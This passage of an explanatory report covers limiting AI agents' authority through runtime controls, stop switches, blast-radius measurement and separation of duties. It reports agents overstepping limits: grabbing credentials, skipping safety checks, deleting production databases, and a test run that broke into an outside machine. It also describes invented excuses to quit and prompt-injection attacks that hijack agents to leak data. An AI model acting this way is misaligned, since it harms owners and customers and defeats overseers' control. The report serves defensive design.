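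Anthropic also moved local tool servers out of the virtual machine. These programs give the agent extra tools, and some could not have worked inside the virtual machine because they needed to reach other programs on the user's computer, such as databases. They now run like any other software the user installs, and a company's administrators decide which ones to allow.

| Design | Who can grant an exception | When |
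|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | The privileged process outside the sandbox, sometimes after a user's approval | During a run, for each command |
| Cowork, first version | Nobody, for anything inside the virtual machine | Never during a run |
| Cowork, after the change | Nobody, by Anthropic's account, for code inside the virtual machine; administrators, for local tools | When administrators enable a tool |

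An administrator's decision to enable a tool is safer than an exception granted during a run, because the agent is not there to argue for the tool and the administrator has time to look into it. But the decision lasts longer, so a mistake affects every later task. Cowork lets companies limit which folders users can share with the agent, and offers a setting that lets the agent write to a folder but not delete from it. An agent with this setting could presumably still ruin a file by overwriting it.

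### Microsoft's move from the model to the runtime

In August 2026, Microsoft described how a year of running Azure SRE Agent had led it to rebuild the product. The original design put the runtime, tools, credentials and any code the model wrote on the same machine. Microsoft reported four failures, none of which involved an attacker. One agent replaced an expired credential with one it had obtained for itself. Another sent a test image to an outside service to read the text in it. A third found a customer's password and saved it to its long-term memory, with a note never to use it. A fourth shut down a virtual machine without finishing its safety checks.

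Microsoft separated the runtime, which holds the policies and obtains credentials, from the code and tools, because code running beside a check can inspect, change or stop it. Adding more checks to the same machine would not have solved this problem. Each agent's code now runs in its own small virtual machine, which can communicate with the runtime only through a narrow interface and has no network access unless a rule allows it. Inside that machine, the agent can install programs and start processes freely.

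The tools still need credentials, but a tool that asks for one receives a placeholder that is useless anywhere else. A proxy at the boundary checks that the placeholder has not been used before and that the request belongs to the current tool call, goes to the approved destination and performs the approved operation. If all of this holds, the proxy inserts a real, short-lived credential into the outgoing request. If the release-repair agent had permission to submit a correction to one branch of the code, it could not use that permission to change another repository, and it would have no real credential to leak.

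Microsoft is still testing a filter that removes passwords from tool results before the model reads them. It is also building a guard that would let low-risk changes run without approval, depending on the operation, its target and how current the supporting evidence is. For now, Microsoft describes a simpler rule for production. The agent can read freely, but it must wait for approval before any change and cannot delete anything. This rule is stricter than the Autonomous mode in the product's documentation.

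Microsoft also found that an agent could sometimes achieve a blocked result through a different tool, and that an outside tool server could expand what it did after Microsoft had approved it. Microsoft has closed both gaps. A company can look for similar gaps by listing the effects it wants to prevent and checking every way the agent could cause them. For the release-repair agent, blocking the database's delete command achieves little if the deployment system can also run a script that empties the tables.

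Microsoft explains well why the controls had to move, but it gives no failure rates from before and after the redesign, so its account doesn't show how much safer the product became.

### Failing closed

The agent that shut down the virtual machine had instructions to complete five safety checks first. After the third check, the logging service became unavailable. The agent recalled an earlier case in which a shutdown had been safe, and it went ahead with this one.

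When a control cannot do its job, it fails closed if the action does not run and fails open if the action runs anyway. In Microsoft's case, the agent decided whether the evidence was sufficient, so the missing checks had no effect. A runtime that failed closed would wait for five recorded passes and treat a missing result as a refusal, regardless of the agent's memory of earlier cases.

The company needs to decide separately for each kind of action whether the agent may continue when the approval service breaks down. The release-repair agent can still read code and settings, because reading them changes nothing, but every change to the live service should wait. A stop switch can also fail closed if, for example, the runtime gives the agent permission to act for one minute at a time and renews it only while the switch is reachable. If the connection breaks, the agent loses its permission within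 a minute, although a network fault could also interrupt a good repair.

### An outage at night

Suppose a bad release takes the company's service offline at three in the morning. The release changed the database format, so the rollback the company authorised in advance would make things worse. The only quick repair is to convert the live records back to the old format, which the agent doesn't have permission to do.

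The agent should not make the repair without permission, even if its diagnosis is correct. A hijacked agent could report the same emergency, and the runtime could not reliably tell the two apart. The agent can still wake the duty engineer, write the conversion script and test it on a copy of the data, so the engineer only has to check the result and authorise the repair.

The company needs a route for this authorisation. Beekley (2022) explains in *How Google SREs Modify Production Resources Securely & Safely* that Google automates most changes to its live systems but provides routes for manual ones, because automation cannot cover every case, especially during an incident. The engineers who use these routes can make mistakes, and attackers can take over their accounts.

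For the release-repair agent, an emergency exception could work as follows. The duty engineer signs in with an account that the agent cannot use and authorises one script, for one table, for 30 minutes. The runtime immediately alerts a second engineer and continues to log every action. The permission expires automatically after 30 minutes, and the team reviews the case the next day. The agent may request an exception, but its request alone must never activate one.

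Engineers also need to practise using the emergency route. *Emergency Response*, a chapter of Google's book on keeping services reliable, describes an outage that lasted longer because nobody had tested the rollback procedures, which turned out to be faulty. A team that first uses its emergency route during an incident may find that the necessary account has expired.

If the duty engineer does not answer, the service stays down. Giving the agent a general power to set rules aside would solve this, but it would be much riskier than adding a second person to the rota.

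### A faulty rule that blocks safe work

Rules can also be wrong. After an expensive mistake, the company might block the agent from submitting any change to the payment code, and later find that the rule also stops it from correcting a spelling error on the payment page. Here too, the agent should report the problem and leave the rule alone. It can draft a narrower rule and leave the spelling error until someone has reviewed the draft.

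A faulty rule is more serious if it locks out the people as well. Ripple, which sells software for holding digital assets, plans for this in its custody system. No single administrator can reconfigure the system, but a "breakglass policy" can force an action through when, for example, a bad policy blocks access and there is no other remedy. The breakglass policy is itself one of the system's governance rules, so nobody needs unlimited power to use it.

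An outage at Google on 12 June 2025 shows how quickly a bad rule can spread. According to the company's report, quoted by Willison (2025), Google had added a policy with unintended blank fields to the data used by Service Control, a system that checks requests against policies. The data reached every region within seconds, and the blank fields made Service Control crash repeatedly in all of them. Google had introduced Service Control's new code region by region, but the faulty part ran only when a policy of this kind arrived. According to ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature*, Google said that activating the feature gradually would have exposed the fault before it reached customers.

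A company that moves its agent's limits into a central checker takes on this risk. It should test new rules on a record of past actions, introduce them gradually, and keep the last working set. Engineers also need a way to restore that set without going through the checker, in case the checker has failed.

### A run that could not stop

The Claude intrusion of January 2026, which Anthropic discovered only in August, began when an agent tried to abandon its task. Anthropic reports that the early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally gave its practice machine the same network address as another machine, which made the practice machine unreachable and the task impossible. The model recognised this and issued the command to abort, but the command failed because Anthropic had misconfigured the software running the test.

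The model tried to give up seven more times. It also looked for other permitted ways to reach its target, then explored further and broke into an outside organisation's machine. The run ended only when the model used up its token budget, a limit it could not raise on how much text it could process.

The failed command does not excuse the intrusion. The model's recorded reasoning contains no question about whether it was authorised to attack these systems, and only 1 percent of the passages mention that the systems might belong to an unrelated party. A working command would have given the model far less opportunity, but might not have prevented the attack. Anthropic has not yet studied this run as closely as the other three incidents.

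The case does show that an agent without the power to override its limits should still be able to stop. Stopping gives the agent no new access, so a runtime can accept a request to stop without approval while refusing any request from the agent to loosen a limit. When the agent asks to stop, the runtime should end the run, cancel the agent's credentials and tell a person why the agent stopped. The company should also test the stop command regularly.

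An agent also has to be willing to accept failure when it can't complete a task legitimately. Anthropic has training tasks that are impossible to complete legitimately, in which the model earns a reward only for accepting failure. It trained one version of Claude Mythos 5 with early forms of these tasks and one without. Employees found the version trained without them much more usable, and there was weak evidence that the tasks made the model lazy. Anthropic therefore released the version trained without them, a decision it now considers a mistake.

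In a later experiment, Anthropic gave a partly trained version of the model a broader set of such training tasks. Anthropic then measured how far the model twisted evidence to justify continuing, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10. The average score was about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model. This suggests that the broader training helped, but the scenarios were simulated and another model assigned the scores.

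Models can also stop too readily. Of the Mythos 5 training episodes that Anthropic flagged for biased reasoning, 18.6 percent involved an invented excuse to give up. If the release-repair agent abandons difficult repairs, customers wait longer. The company can track how often the agent stops and check a sample of the reasons, which is safer than making it harder for the agent to stop.

### What a stop switch must do

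People need a way to stop the agent that does not depend on the model's cooperation. Summer Yue's messages failed to stop OpenClaw from deleting e-mails because they were only more text for the model to process. A stop switch outside the model makes the runtime refuse further tool calls and cancels the agent's credentials, so any process the agent has left running also loses access.

In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an early OpenAI white paper on the subject, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues argue that a user should be able to stop either one category of actions, such as payments, or the whole agent. The stop command should also reach every sub-agent the agent has started. They suggest that more than one party should be able to stop a harmful agent, including the operator of the data centre where it runs. A shutdown could also start automatically when warning signs cross a threshold,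 much as stock exchanges halt trading after a sharp fall.

Stopping an agent suddenly can cause harm. If an agent has invited two of five people to a meeting when someone stops it, those two may turn up to a meeting that isn't happening. Shavit and colleagues recommend preparing a fallback before the work begins, such as a script that tells anyone already invited that the meeting may not take place. For the release-repair agent, a stop halfway through a rollback could leave 20 servers on the old version and 20 on the new one. The deployment system should be able to finish or reverse a rollback without the agent, which would also help if the agent crashed.

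This becomes harder as tasks grow more complicated, because a safe shutdown may require judgement. Shavit and colleagues suggest that a separate agent might handle the shutdown, but the company would need a way to stop that agent too. For a small set of known operations, ordinary scripts are easier to test than an agent.

### Lost usefulness and added protection

Removing agent override costs the company something only when the agent would have been right to break a rule and a person could not authorise the exception in time. Suppose this happens *n* times a year, waiting for a person takes an extra *t* minutes each time, and each minute of outage costs *c*. The yearly cost is *n* × *t* × *c*. If the power to override would cause damage *D* with a yearly probability *q*, removing it is worthwhile when

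*q* × *D* > *n* × *t* × *c*

In this invented example, two such outages a year, each prolonged by 20 minutes at $1,000 per minute, cost the company $40,000 a year. If a misused override could destroy the live database and cause $5 million in damage, removing the power saves money on average once the yearly chance of misuse exceeds 0.8 percent. A company with very expensive outages and good backups might find the override worth keeping, though authorising particular repairs in advance would still be safer.

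The probability *q* is hard to estimate and can change with every new model. Anthropic simulated coding tasks that a model could complete only by crossing a boundary. Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59 percent of runs, Opus 5 in 15 percent and Mythos 5.1 in none. A company that relied on its model's restraint would have to reassess the risk at each upgrade, whereas a database that blocks the agent's deletions will block them whichever model the agent uses.

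External limits can also make an agent more useful. Claude Code's sandbox greatly reduced the number of permission prompts, and Microsoft lets its agent work freely inside a virtual machine because the important controls are outside it. The gain is largest for work that the company can fully contain, such as testing a fix on a copy of the code, and smallest for work on the live service, where the agent needs access to the systems that the limits protect.

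## What blast radius means and how to measure it

An agent that cannot change its own limits can still do harm with the access its work requires. Its blast radius is everything it could damage or disclose, if compromised, before it needs new authorisation. Jarmak derives this from the agent's effective capabilities, which are everything it can do with the credentials, file permissions, network routes and tools it can reach, and through other services that will act on its request. The blast radius does not depend on the assigned task, so an agent told to correct a spelling error has an administrator's blast radius if it runs with an administrator's key.

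PocketOS, which sells software to car rental companies, experienced this in April 2026. According to a report in the AI Incident Database (2026), a coding agent hit a credential problem during routine work in the company's staging environment, a test copy of its service. The agent found a key in an unrelated file and used it to delete the production database and its backups in a single request. PocketOS's founder said that the key had blanket access and that the hosting company, Railway, neither asked for confirmation nor restricted the key to one environment, according to Particle.news' *Claude-Powered Agent Wipes PocketOS Production Database and Backups*. Although the task concerned only the test copy, the live data was within the blast radius as soon as the agent could read the file containing the key.

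This appears to be the nine-second deletion that Jarmak describes as unrecoverable, but Railway later restored the data from off-site copies. Those copies had survived because the key did not give access to them. Until the data was restored, PocketOS had to work from a three-month-old backup.

Reported harm from AI agents often extends beyond the project folder. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* classified 207 incidents and exploits by their effects and found such harm in 42 percent of the reports. System files accounted for 15 percent of all reports, the user's other files for 14 percent and secrets such as passwords for 13 percent. Confining agents to the project folder would break some legitimate work, because installing a program often means writing to shared folders.

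### The disputed outage at Amazon

An agent can also get too much power from the person who starts it. This may have happened in the Amazon outage of December 2025, when Kiro reportedly deleted and recreated the environment it was working on.

Amazon employees gave their account to the Financial Times. According to Tech Newsday's *AWS outage tied to AI coding assistant’s mistake* (2026), Kiro normally needs two people's approval before it deploys a change. In this case it had inherited its operator's elevated permissions, and a configuration error had given it wider access than intended. The Decoder reports that employees also described a second incident involving Amazon Q Developer, another of the company's AI tools.

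Amazon blames the interruption on a misconfigured role (a named set of permissions). It says the same interruption could have happened with any developer tool or by hand, and that no customer asked about it. It calls the claim of a second outage in its cloud business "entirely false".

A similar dispute followed in March 2026 over outages in Amazon's online shop. Fortune (2026) reports that internal documents originally named AI-assisted changes as a factor in a "trend of incidents", and that the reference disappeared before the meeting to discuss them. Amazon replied that only one of the recent incidents had involved AI tools and that AI had not caused it. It conceded, however, that its systems had let a user's error have "broader impact than it should have".

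The two sides in the Kiro case disagree about whose mistake it was, but both describe access that was too wide, and the blast radius depends only on the access. If Kiro had worked under its own role, without permission to delete the environment, the deletion that the employees describe could not have happened. Amazon now requires peer review for production access, which makes a bad change less likely but does not by itself reduce what a role can do once a reviewer has approved its use.

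### An inventory for the release-repair agent

One way to find an agent's blast radius is to draw a graph of its permissions, with a point for each account, credential, service and data store, and an arrow wherever one gives access to another. The blast radius includes everything the agent can reach by following the arrows. *SoK* (2025), a survey of trust and authorisation in agent systems, describes methods that use such a graph to define the scope of an attack as every resource the attacker's account can reach.

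Suppose the company, to save time, gave the release-repair agent four keys. Three open one system each (the code repository, the deployment system and the staff chat), and the fourth opens both the production database and the backups.

| System | Read | Change | Delete | Send |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code repository | Code and history | Code on any branch | Branches | – |
| Deployment system | Settings and logs | The version in service | Services | – |
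| Production database | Customer records | Customer records | Customer records | – |
| Backups | Copies of customer records | How long copies last | Copies | – |
| Staff chat | Conversations | – | – | Messages to staff and an outside supplier |

The database key gives the agent six of its 14 powers, three over the live records and three over the backups. Withdrawing the key removes only the three over the backups, leaving 11, because the agent can still read, change and delete live records through the deployment system. That system has its own access to the database, because some releases change the format of the data, and it runs any script that an authorised account submits. To reduce the number to eight, the company must also stop the deployment system from accepting the agent's scripts. An inventory that lists only the tools named in the agent's instructions would miss this route.

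A plain count of risky tools treats deleting the customer database and deleting a code branch as equally serious. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) reports the number of risky tools available to an agent at each step, as well as a weighted total in which an irreversible high-risk tool counts four times as much as a reversible medium-risk one.

Even a weighted total can mislead, because the weight of one power may depend on whether the agent has another. If the company withdraws only the agent's access to the backups, the agent loses just three of its 14 powers, but deleting the live records then causes an outage and a restoration instead of a permanent loss. PocketOS got its data back for the same reason.

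The agent with the smallest blast radius is one with no access at all, so a company should measure usefulness too. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* also records how often the tool an agent needs next is available, and how many legitimate tasks fail because a necessary tool was never available. Anthropic's products show this trade-off. In the claude.ai chat service, Claude runs code in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers, with no access to the user's own files. Anthropic describes the blast radius as minimal but says that what Claude can do there is equally limited. Claude Code can damage the developer's local workspace, but it is useful largely because it can work there.

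Read access is usually less dangerous than write access, and agents that see too little make poor decisions. Jarmak cites one organisation whose agents reasoned from incomplete information because their permissions were too narrow. But an agent can leak anything it reads through what it writes. The release-repair agent needs to know when the last good backup was made and whether a test restoration worked. It can get both facts from a status page, without access to the customer records in the backup.

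The company should then test the inventory, because a diagram may not match the real settings. Jarmak recommends two tests. In the first, the agent uses its ordinary account to attempt a forbidden change, and the system enforcing the limit must refuse it. In the second, the agent has temporary permission to roll back one service, and the rollback must work while neighbouring destructive actions still fail. The company should repeat these tests whenever it changes a role or a tool. It should also have the release-repair agent try to delete a dummy record, both directly and through the deployment system.

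### Reach, likelihood and severity

Blast radius is easy to confuse with three other measures of risk.

| Measure | What it means for the release-repair agent |
|---|---|
| Likelihood of failure | How probable it is that the agent becomes compromised within a year |
| Attack success rate | The share of attacks in a test that achieve their aim |
| Severity of one action | The harm from, say, one unwanted rollback |
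| Blast radius | Everything the agent could damage or disclose once compromised |

An agent can do well on one of these and badly on another. *Data Agents Under Attack* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 150 hijacking attempts on each of four open-source agents that analyse databases, and how far the effects of each attempt spread. The results for two of the agents were as follows.

| Furthest effect of the attack | DataInterpreter | DB-GPT |
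|---|---|---|
| None | 76.0% | 59.3% |
| A single response | 6.7% | 10.7% |
| The rest of the session | 8.0% | 18.7% |
| The agent's own container or sandbox | 0.0% | 11.3% |
| The host computer, the network or files outside the workspace | 9.3% | 0.0% |

Attacks on DataInterpreter succeeded less often than attacks on DB-GPT, but some reached further. They had some effect in 24.0 percent of attempts on DataInterpreter, compared with 40.7 percent on DB-GPT. However, 9.3 percent of attempts on DataInterpreter reached the host or beyond, the highest share of the four agents, while DB-GPT's sandbox kept every attack away from the host. DataInterpreter's success rate was also low partly because the agent often failed to connect to the database.

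This scale ranks attacks by how many technical boundaries they cross, regardless of the value of what they reach. An attack that discloses a patient's medical history in a single response would rank below one that leaves a harmless file on the host computer.

*What Can One Bad Tool Call Destroy?* introduces DamageFlow, a benchmark meant to account for value as well. It puts agents in simulated e-mail, document, code and tool-registry systems, attacks them, and compares the state of each system before and after, so the results reflect what an agent did rather than how it explained its actions. DamageFlow rates each unauthorised effect by the sensitivity of the resource, the impact of the action, how far the effect spreads and how hard recovery is, then combines the ratings into a Blast Radius Score.

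In a pilot with 80 scenarios, two agents had the same 20 percent attack success rate, but their Blast Radius Scores differed by a factor of 89. That factor depends on the weights given to the score's four components, and 80 scenarios is a small sample. Still, a difference this large suggests that the success rate alone is a poor guide for choosing an agent.

The benchmark's companion system, BlastGuard, derives an agent's permissions from the user's request, tracks untrusted text and tests changes before committing them. It reduced the damage in the pilot while keeping usefulness on harmless tasks at 87.5 percent.

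DamageFlow measures the damage an agent does during a test, which may be much less than the damage it could do. If an agent holds a key to the backups but never uses it in any of the 80 scenarios, the key adds nothing to the agent's score. An inventory would include the key, but would not show which powers attackers manage to exploit. A company that can do both should start with the inventory, because a test can cover only the systems that somebody thought to include.

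### Permissions that are dangerous together

To leak confidential files, an agent must be able to both read them and send data outside the company. An agent with both permissions can leak the files without exceeding either one.

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. If an agent has all three, an outsider can plant an instruction in the untrusted content and receive the private data through the external channel. The release-repair agent's four keys give it this combination. It can read customer records, the logs contain text from outsiders, and an outside supplier takes part in the staff chat. The agent needs the logs for its work, so the company should withdraw its access to customer records or restrict it to channels without outsiders. Either change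 would prevent this kind of leak, though a hijacked agent could still delete things.

A reviewer who checks permissions one at a time will not notice dangerous combinations of powers. The release-repair agent's 14 powers form 91 pairs (14 × 13 / 2), and some dangerous combinations need three or more powers.

A single entry in a list of permissions can also grant several powers. Companies often limit an agent's network access to approved web addresses, but an address usually offers many functions. A site approved for software downloads may also let the agent publish files, send messages or create accounts. Files were stolen through Claude Cowork this way, and Anthropic now recommends treating each approved address as a grant of every function behind it. The company should therefore list those functions in its inventory and, where it can, approve particular functions and accounts instead of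 the whole address.

Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, recommend nested limits for actions that are safe individually but dangerous collectively. A sandbox around the program sits inside limits on files, network access, the rate of requests and total spending. The limits on rate and spending help when an agent must keep a permission. If the release-repair agent may read ten customer records per repair, a hijacker can still steal ten, but not the whole table.

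### How *Bounded Agents* narrows authority at each delegation

*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) combines these ideas in one system, which forbids certain combinations and limits cumulative damage and delegation. An enforcement point outside the model keeps a signed record of what each agent in a chain may do and what the session has already done. It allows a tool call only if the agent has a valid identity, the required permissions and enough budget left. The call must also belong to the current task, fit its declared purpose and have any necessary approval, and the log must be available.

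Each agent's scope *S* has four parts, which are the resources *R* it may use, the types of action *A* it may take, the classes of data *D* it may handle and the combinations of actions *X* it may not perform. When an agent delegates work, the system combines the agent's scope with the scope of the sub-agent's role:

*S*<sub>1</sub> ⊓ *S*<sub>2</sub> = (*R*<sub>1</sub> ∩ *R*<sub>2</sub>, *A*<sub>1</sub> ∩ *A*<sub>2</sub>, *D*<sub>1</sub> ∩ *D*<sub>2</sub>, *X*<sub>1</sub> ∪ *X*<sub>2</sub>)

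A sub-agent gets only the permissions that appear in both the main agent's scope and its own, but it inherits the prohibitions of both. Suppose the release-repair agent may use the logs, the settings and the deployment system, and it starts a sub-agent whose role covers the logs and the staff chat. The sub-agent can use only the logs. If the main agent is forbidden to combine reading customer records with sending outside messages, the sub-agent is too.

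The system also sets six budgets at the start of a session. They limit the length of the delegation chain, the cumulative blast radius, the number of irreversible effects, the sensitivity of the data, the mixing of domains and the computing cost. These limits can fall along the chain but never rise, and whatever the agents above a sub-agent have already used counts against its budgets.

For the blast-radius budget, every resource gets a score between 0 and 1. By default, 40 percent of the score reflects how many people or systems the resource affects, 40 percent how hard the damage would be to reverse, and 20 percent how sensitive the data is. Muruaga then defines the maximal blast radius of agent *i* in the chain as

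*BR*<sub>max</sub>(*i*) = *R*(*i*) ∩ {*r* : blast(*r*) ≤ β<sub>max</sub>(*i*) − β<sub>consumed</sub>(*i*)}

Here *R*(*i*) is the set of resources in the agent's scope, blast(*r*) is the score of resource *r*, β<sub>max</sub> is the ceiling and β<sub>consumed</sub> is the amount already used. The formula gives the set of permitted resources whose score fits within the remaining budget.

For example, suppose a main agent has a ceiling of 1.0 and has used 0.2, so 0.8 remains. It starts a sub-agent, whose ceiling is by default 70 percent of its parent's, or 0.7. The sub-agent inherits the 0.2 already used, so it has 0.5 left. If both scopes include the four resources below, with Muruaga's illustrative scores, the two agents can reach the following.

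| Resource | Score | Main agent (0.8 left) | Sub-agent (0.5 left) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar entry | 0.14 | Yes | Yes |
| Shared team document | 0.40 | Yes | Yes |
| Customer's personal record | 0.72 | Yes | No |
| Production database | 0.88 | No | No |

The sub-agent may not be able to use everything marked "Yes", because the budget is cumulative. After it uses the shared document, it has 0.10 left, which is too little even for the calendar entry.

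Muruaga proves that the maximal blast radius cannot grow along the delegation chain. Delegation intersects a sub-agent's resources with its parent's, so the sub-agent gets nothing the parent lacked. The sub-agent's budget ceiling is no higher than the parent's and its consumption is no lower, so any resource that fits within its remaining budget also fit within the parent's. Neither set in the definition can therefore grow, and neither can their overlap. The same argument applies at each further delegation. An attacker who takes over a sub-agent can do no more damage than the sub-agent's place in the chain allows.

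The theorem does not guarantee that the blast radius is small. It would hold even if the company scored its production database at 0.1, in which case nearly every agent could use the database without exceeding its own limit.

A second theorem covers combinations of actions. If every forbidden outcome requires at least one pair of action types on the list *X*, no sequence of permitted actions can produce one. When an agent requests the second action of a pair, the first is already in the session's record, so the system refuses the request. The system can also forbid ordered sequences of three or more actions.

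Grouping tools by type keeps the list manageable. One test environment had 32 tools, which form 496 pairs. Muruaga sorted them into eight types, which form only 28 pairs, and needed to forbid seven pairs and eight longer sequences.

### Tests with inserted attacks

Muruaga assumed that the model was already compromised, so that the test of the system would not rely on the model's resistance to manipulation. The main test used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents carry out office, banking, travel and chat tasks. After the agent's first legitimate tool call, the test software inserted the harmful call that an attacker would want. The test covered 609 combinations of task and attack.

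| Type of attack | Success without the system | Success with it |
|---|---|---|
| Leaking data or money | 75–100%, depending on the domain | 0% in all four domains |
| Destroying data | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| Manipulation, such as false calendar entries | 90.5% | 12.1% |

Eighteen attacks succeeded against the system. In 14 of them, the harmful action was of the same type as the user's task, so the system could not tell them apart. The other four succeeded because the list of forbidden combinations was missing a pair.

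The protection made the agents less useful. Across 949 combinations of task and attack, Claude Sonnet 4.6's completion rate for user tasks fell by 8.6 percentage points when the test simulated human approval for actions that needed it, and by 13.9 points when the system refused those actions. With simulated approval, the rate barely changed for travel tasks but fell by 13.0 points for chat tasks. Real approvers would also take time to answer and sometimes make mistakes. These results are not unique to Muruaga's design. Progent, an earlier system for restricting agents' tools, also reduced attack success to zero in a comparison with hand-written rules, with about the same usefulness.

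The absence of leaks is not very surprising, because leaks in the benchmark generally require an agent to obtain something and then send it, and the system forbids those combinations. The result confirms that the software applies its rules correctly, but a company still has to know which combinations to forbid. On another benchmark, InjecAgent, Muruaga found that none of 544 attempted data thefts succeeded with the full list of forbidden pairs, but 39.9 percent succeeded when one pair was missing.

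Mislabelled tools have a similar effect. On a third benchmark, 60 of 200 stealthy attacks succeeded because two tools that export data were labelled as ordinary writing tools. A list of combinations also cannot stop harm that takes only one permitted action. In InjecAgent, 60.4 percent of the attacks that aimed at direct harm instead of theft still succeeded. Stopping those attacks requires checks on the details of a call, such as who receives a payment.

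### What the guarantees assume

Above all, the proofs assume that nobody has compromised the enforcement system, which includes the identity service, the rules, the approval service and the log store. An attacker who controls this system can ignore every budget and prohibition. The second theorem also needs a complete list of forbidden combinations. Muruaga's procedure checks the list against the harmful outcomes a company has identified, so it cannot reveal an outcome that nobody considered.

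The system must also check actions one at a time, because otherwise two sub-agents could each pass the check before either action entered the record. The guarantee about combinations of actions covers only those within a single session. Muruaga tested the system only on synthetic benchmarks, designed the adaptive attacks personally and has not had a computer check the proofs.

The user's request can create a further gap, because some legitimate tasks need a combination that the list forbids. The declared purpose of a session may therefore exempt particular pairs before work begins. If an engineer asks the release-repair agent to read the crash logs and e-mail a report to an outside supplier, the session has to allow both reading and sending. The theorem then no longer rules out a leak through that pair, so the company has to check the e-mail's recipient and contents.

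## Splitting duties between agents and teams

A list of forbidden combinations, such as Muruaga's, lets one agent hold two dangerous powers but stops it from using them together. If the list omits a combination, the agent can cause harm alone. A company can avoid depending on the list by giving the two powers to different agents, with different credentials and preferably different owners.

### Least privilege and separation of duties

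The principles behind splitting duties long predate AI agents. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight principles for securing computers that many people share. Under one of them, least privilege, every program and user has only the privileges the job requires. This limits the damage from a mistake and leaves fewer programs to examine when someone misuses a privilege.

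Separation of privilege means a lock needs two keys instead of one. Different people, programs or organisations can then hold the keys, so that "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to open it. Saltzer and Schroeder cite as examples a bank's safe-deposit box and a nuclear weapon that fires only if two people give the correct command.

An agent can satisfy least privilege and still have too much power. If the release-repair agent's job is to write a correction, approve it and release it, least privilege lets it do all three. Separation of privilege would give at least the approval to someone else.

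In 1987, Clark and Wilson brought separation of duties, a related rule from accounting, into computer security. Under this rule, no single party can carry out every step of a sensitive operation. Clark and Wilson argued that businesses mainly need to keep their records correct, whereas military systems mainly protect secrets. Businesses had long used the rule to prevent fraud. For example, one clerk prepares a payment voucher, a supervisor approves it, and a different clerk issues the cheque, so a false payment requires all three to collude.

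Splitting duties between people also deters fraud, because a colleague asked to take part may refuse and report it. Two agents running the same model offer less protection, because a text that misleads one may well mislead the other.

### Four ways to split the work

| Split by | Example | Harm it prevents | Harm it leaves possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function | Different parties propose, approve, execute and record a change | An agent approves its own change or rewrites the record of it | Misuse of whichever step an agent holds |
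| Environment | Separate credentials for test, production and backup systems | A mistake in testing reaches customers, or one deletion destroys both the data and its copies | Any damage within one environment |
| Data | One agent reads logs, another reads customer records | One agent discloses everything | Disclosure of the part it holds |
| Owning team | Different teams administer the agent, its log and the backups | One stolen administrator account changes every part | Errors that several teams share |

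These splits address different failures, so a company may need several of them. PocketOS had a test environment, but the separation did not protect production because the same key worked in both. Similarly, a split between proposing and executing cannot be enforced if both agents use the same account, because the deployment system cannot distinguish their requests.

### Dividing the release-repair agent

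The company could replace the release-repair agent with four parts. A reader examines the crash logs and settings and fills in a short report with fixed fields, such as the service, the version and the type of error. A proposer receives the report, reads the code, and writes a fix on a separate copy or requests a rollback. An executor deploys approved versions. A log and backup service, owned by another team, stores records of their work and copies of the customer database.

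| Part | Harm it could do if compromised | Harm beyond its reach |
|---|---|---|
| Reader | Give a false diagnosis, or pass on secrets it finds in the logs | Changing code or the live service |
| Proposer | Write harmful code, or request a needless rollback | Releasing or rolling back anything |
| Executor | Withhold or delay a repair | Writing code, reading customer records, deleting backups |
| Log and backup service | Destroy the log and the backups, or disclose customer records | Changing the live service |

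The executor's row is accurate only if the deployment system itself checks each approval. If the executor did the checking, a compromised one could deploy any old version of any service. The executor also does not need a language model. An ordinary program can accept a service name, a version number and an approval, and planted text cannot make it do anything else.

The log and backup service is the most dangerous part because it has to copy every customer record. To reduce this risk, the database can encrypt each copy before sending it, using a key that the service does not have. The team that owns the service should also use separate credentials for the log and the backups. Otherwise, someone who stole one set of credentials could destroy both the evidence of an attack and the backups needed to recover from it.

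None of the four parts has permission to delete live customer records. Some of the added safety therefore comes from withholding that permission, which the company could have done with a single agent.

Harmful code from the proposer could still delete records once it was running in the live service, but only if the proposer was compromised and the reviewer missed the problem. The protection therefore depends on how likely the two failures are to occur together.

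### Expected loss before and after a split

Suppose four systems are each worth *L*, and a compromised agent destroys every system it holds. If one agent holds all four and has a probability *p* of being compromised in a year, the expected loss that year is *p* × 4*L*. If four agents hold one system each, and each has the same probability of being compromised, the expected loss is 4 × *pL*, the same amount.

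With *p* = 0.01 and independent failures, the two arrangements compare as follows.

| | One agent with four systems | Four agents with one system each |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss per year | 0.04*L* | 0.04*L* |
| Chance of losing at least one system | 1% | 3.9% |
| Chance of losing all four | 1% | 1 in 100 million |

The split makes a total loss far less likely, but the company loses something almost four times as often. Whether this is an improvement depends on how well the company can withstand small losses compared with a total one.

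A split lowers the expected loss if it also reduces exposure. Suppose only the reader handles text from outsiders, so its probability of compromise stays at 0.01 while that of each of the other three agents falls to 0.002. The expected loss is then 0.01*L* + 3 × 0.002*L* = 0.016*L*, a reduction of 60 percent. If all four agents read the raw logs, the expected loss stays at 0.04*L* despite the split.

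The calculation also assumes that losses add up, which is false for a live database and its backups. In a hypothetical example, losing both costs $5 million, losing only the live data costs $200,000 for an outage and a restoration, and losing only the backups costs $20,000 for new copies. If one agent controls both and *p* = 0.01, the expected loss is $50,000 a year. If two independent agents control one each, with the same *p*, the expected loss is about $2,700 a year.

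### When harm requires two compromised agents

If harm requires two agents to be compromised in the same year, and their failures are independent, its probability is *p*<sup>2</sup>. Failures that tend to occur together have a positive correlation *r*, which is 0 for independent failures and 1 if the agents always fail together. For two events with the same probability *p*, the definition of correlation is

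*r* = (*P*(both) − *p*<sup>2</sup>) / (*p*(1 − *p*))

Rearranging this gives

*P*(both) = *p*<sup>2</sup> + *rp*(1 − *p*)

For *p* = 0.01, even a small correlation matters.

| Correlation *r* | Chance that both are compromised | Chance that the second is compromised if the first is |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 1% |
| 0.01 | 0.02% | 2% |
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 11% |
| 0.3 | 0.31% | 31% |
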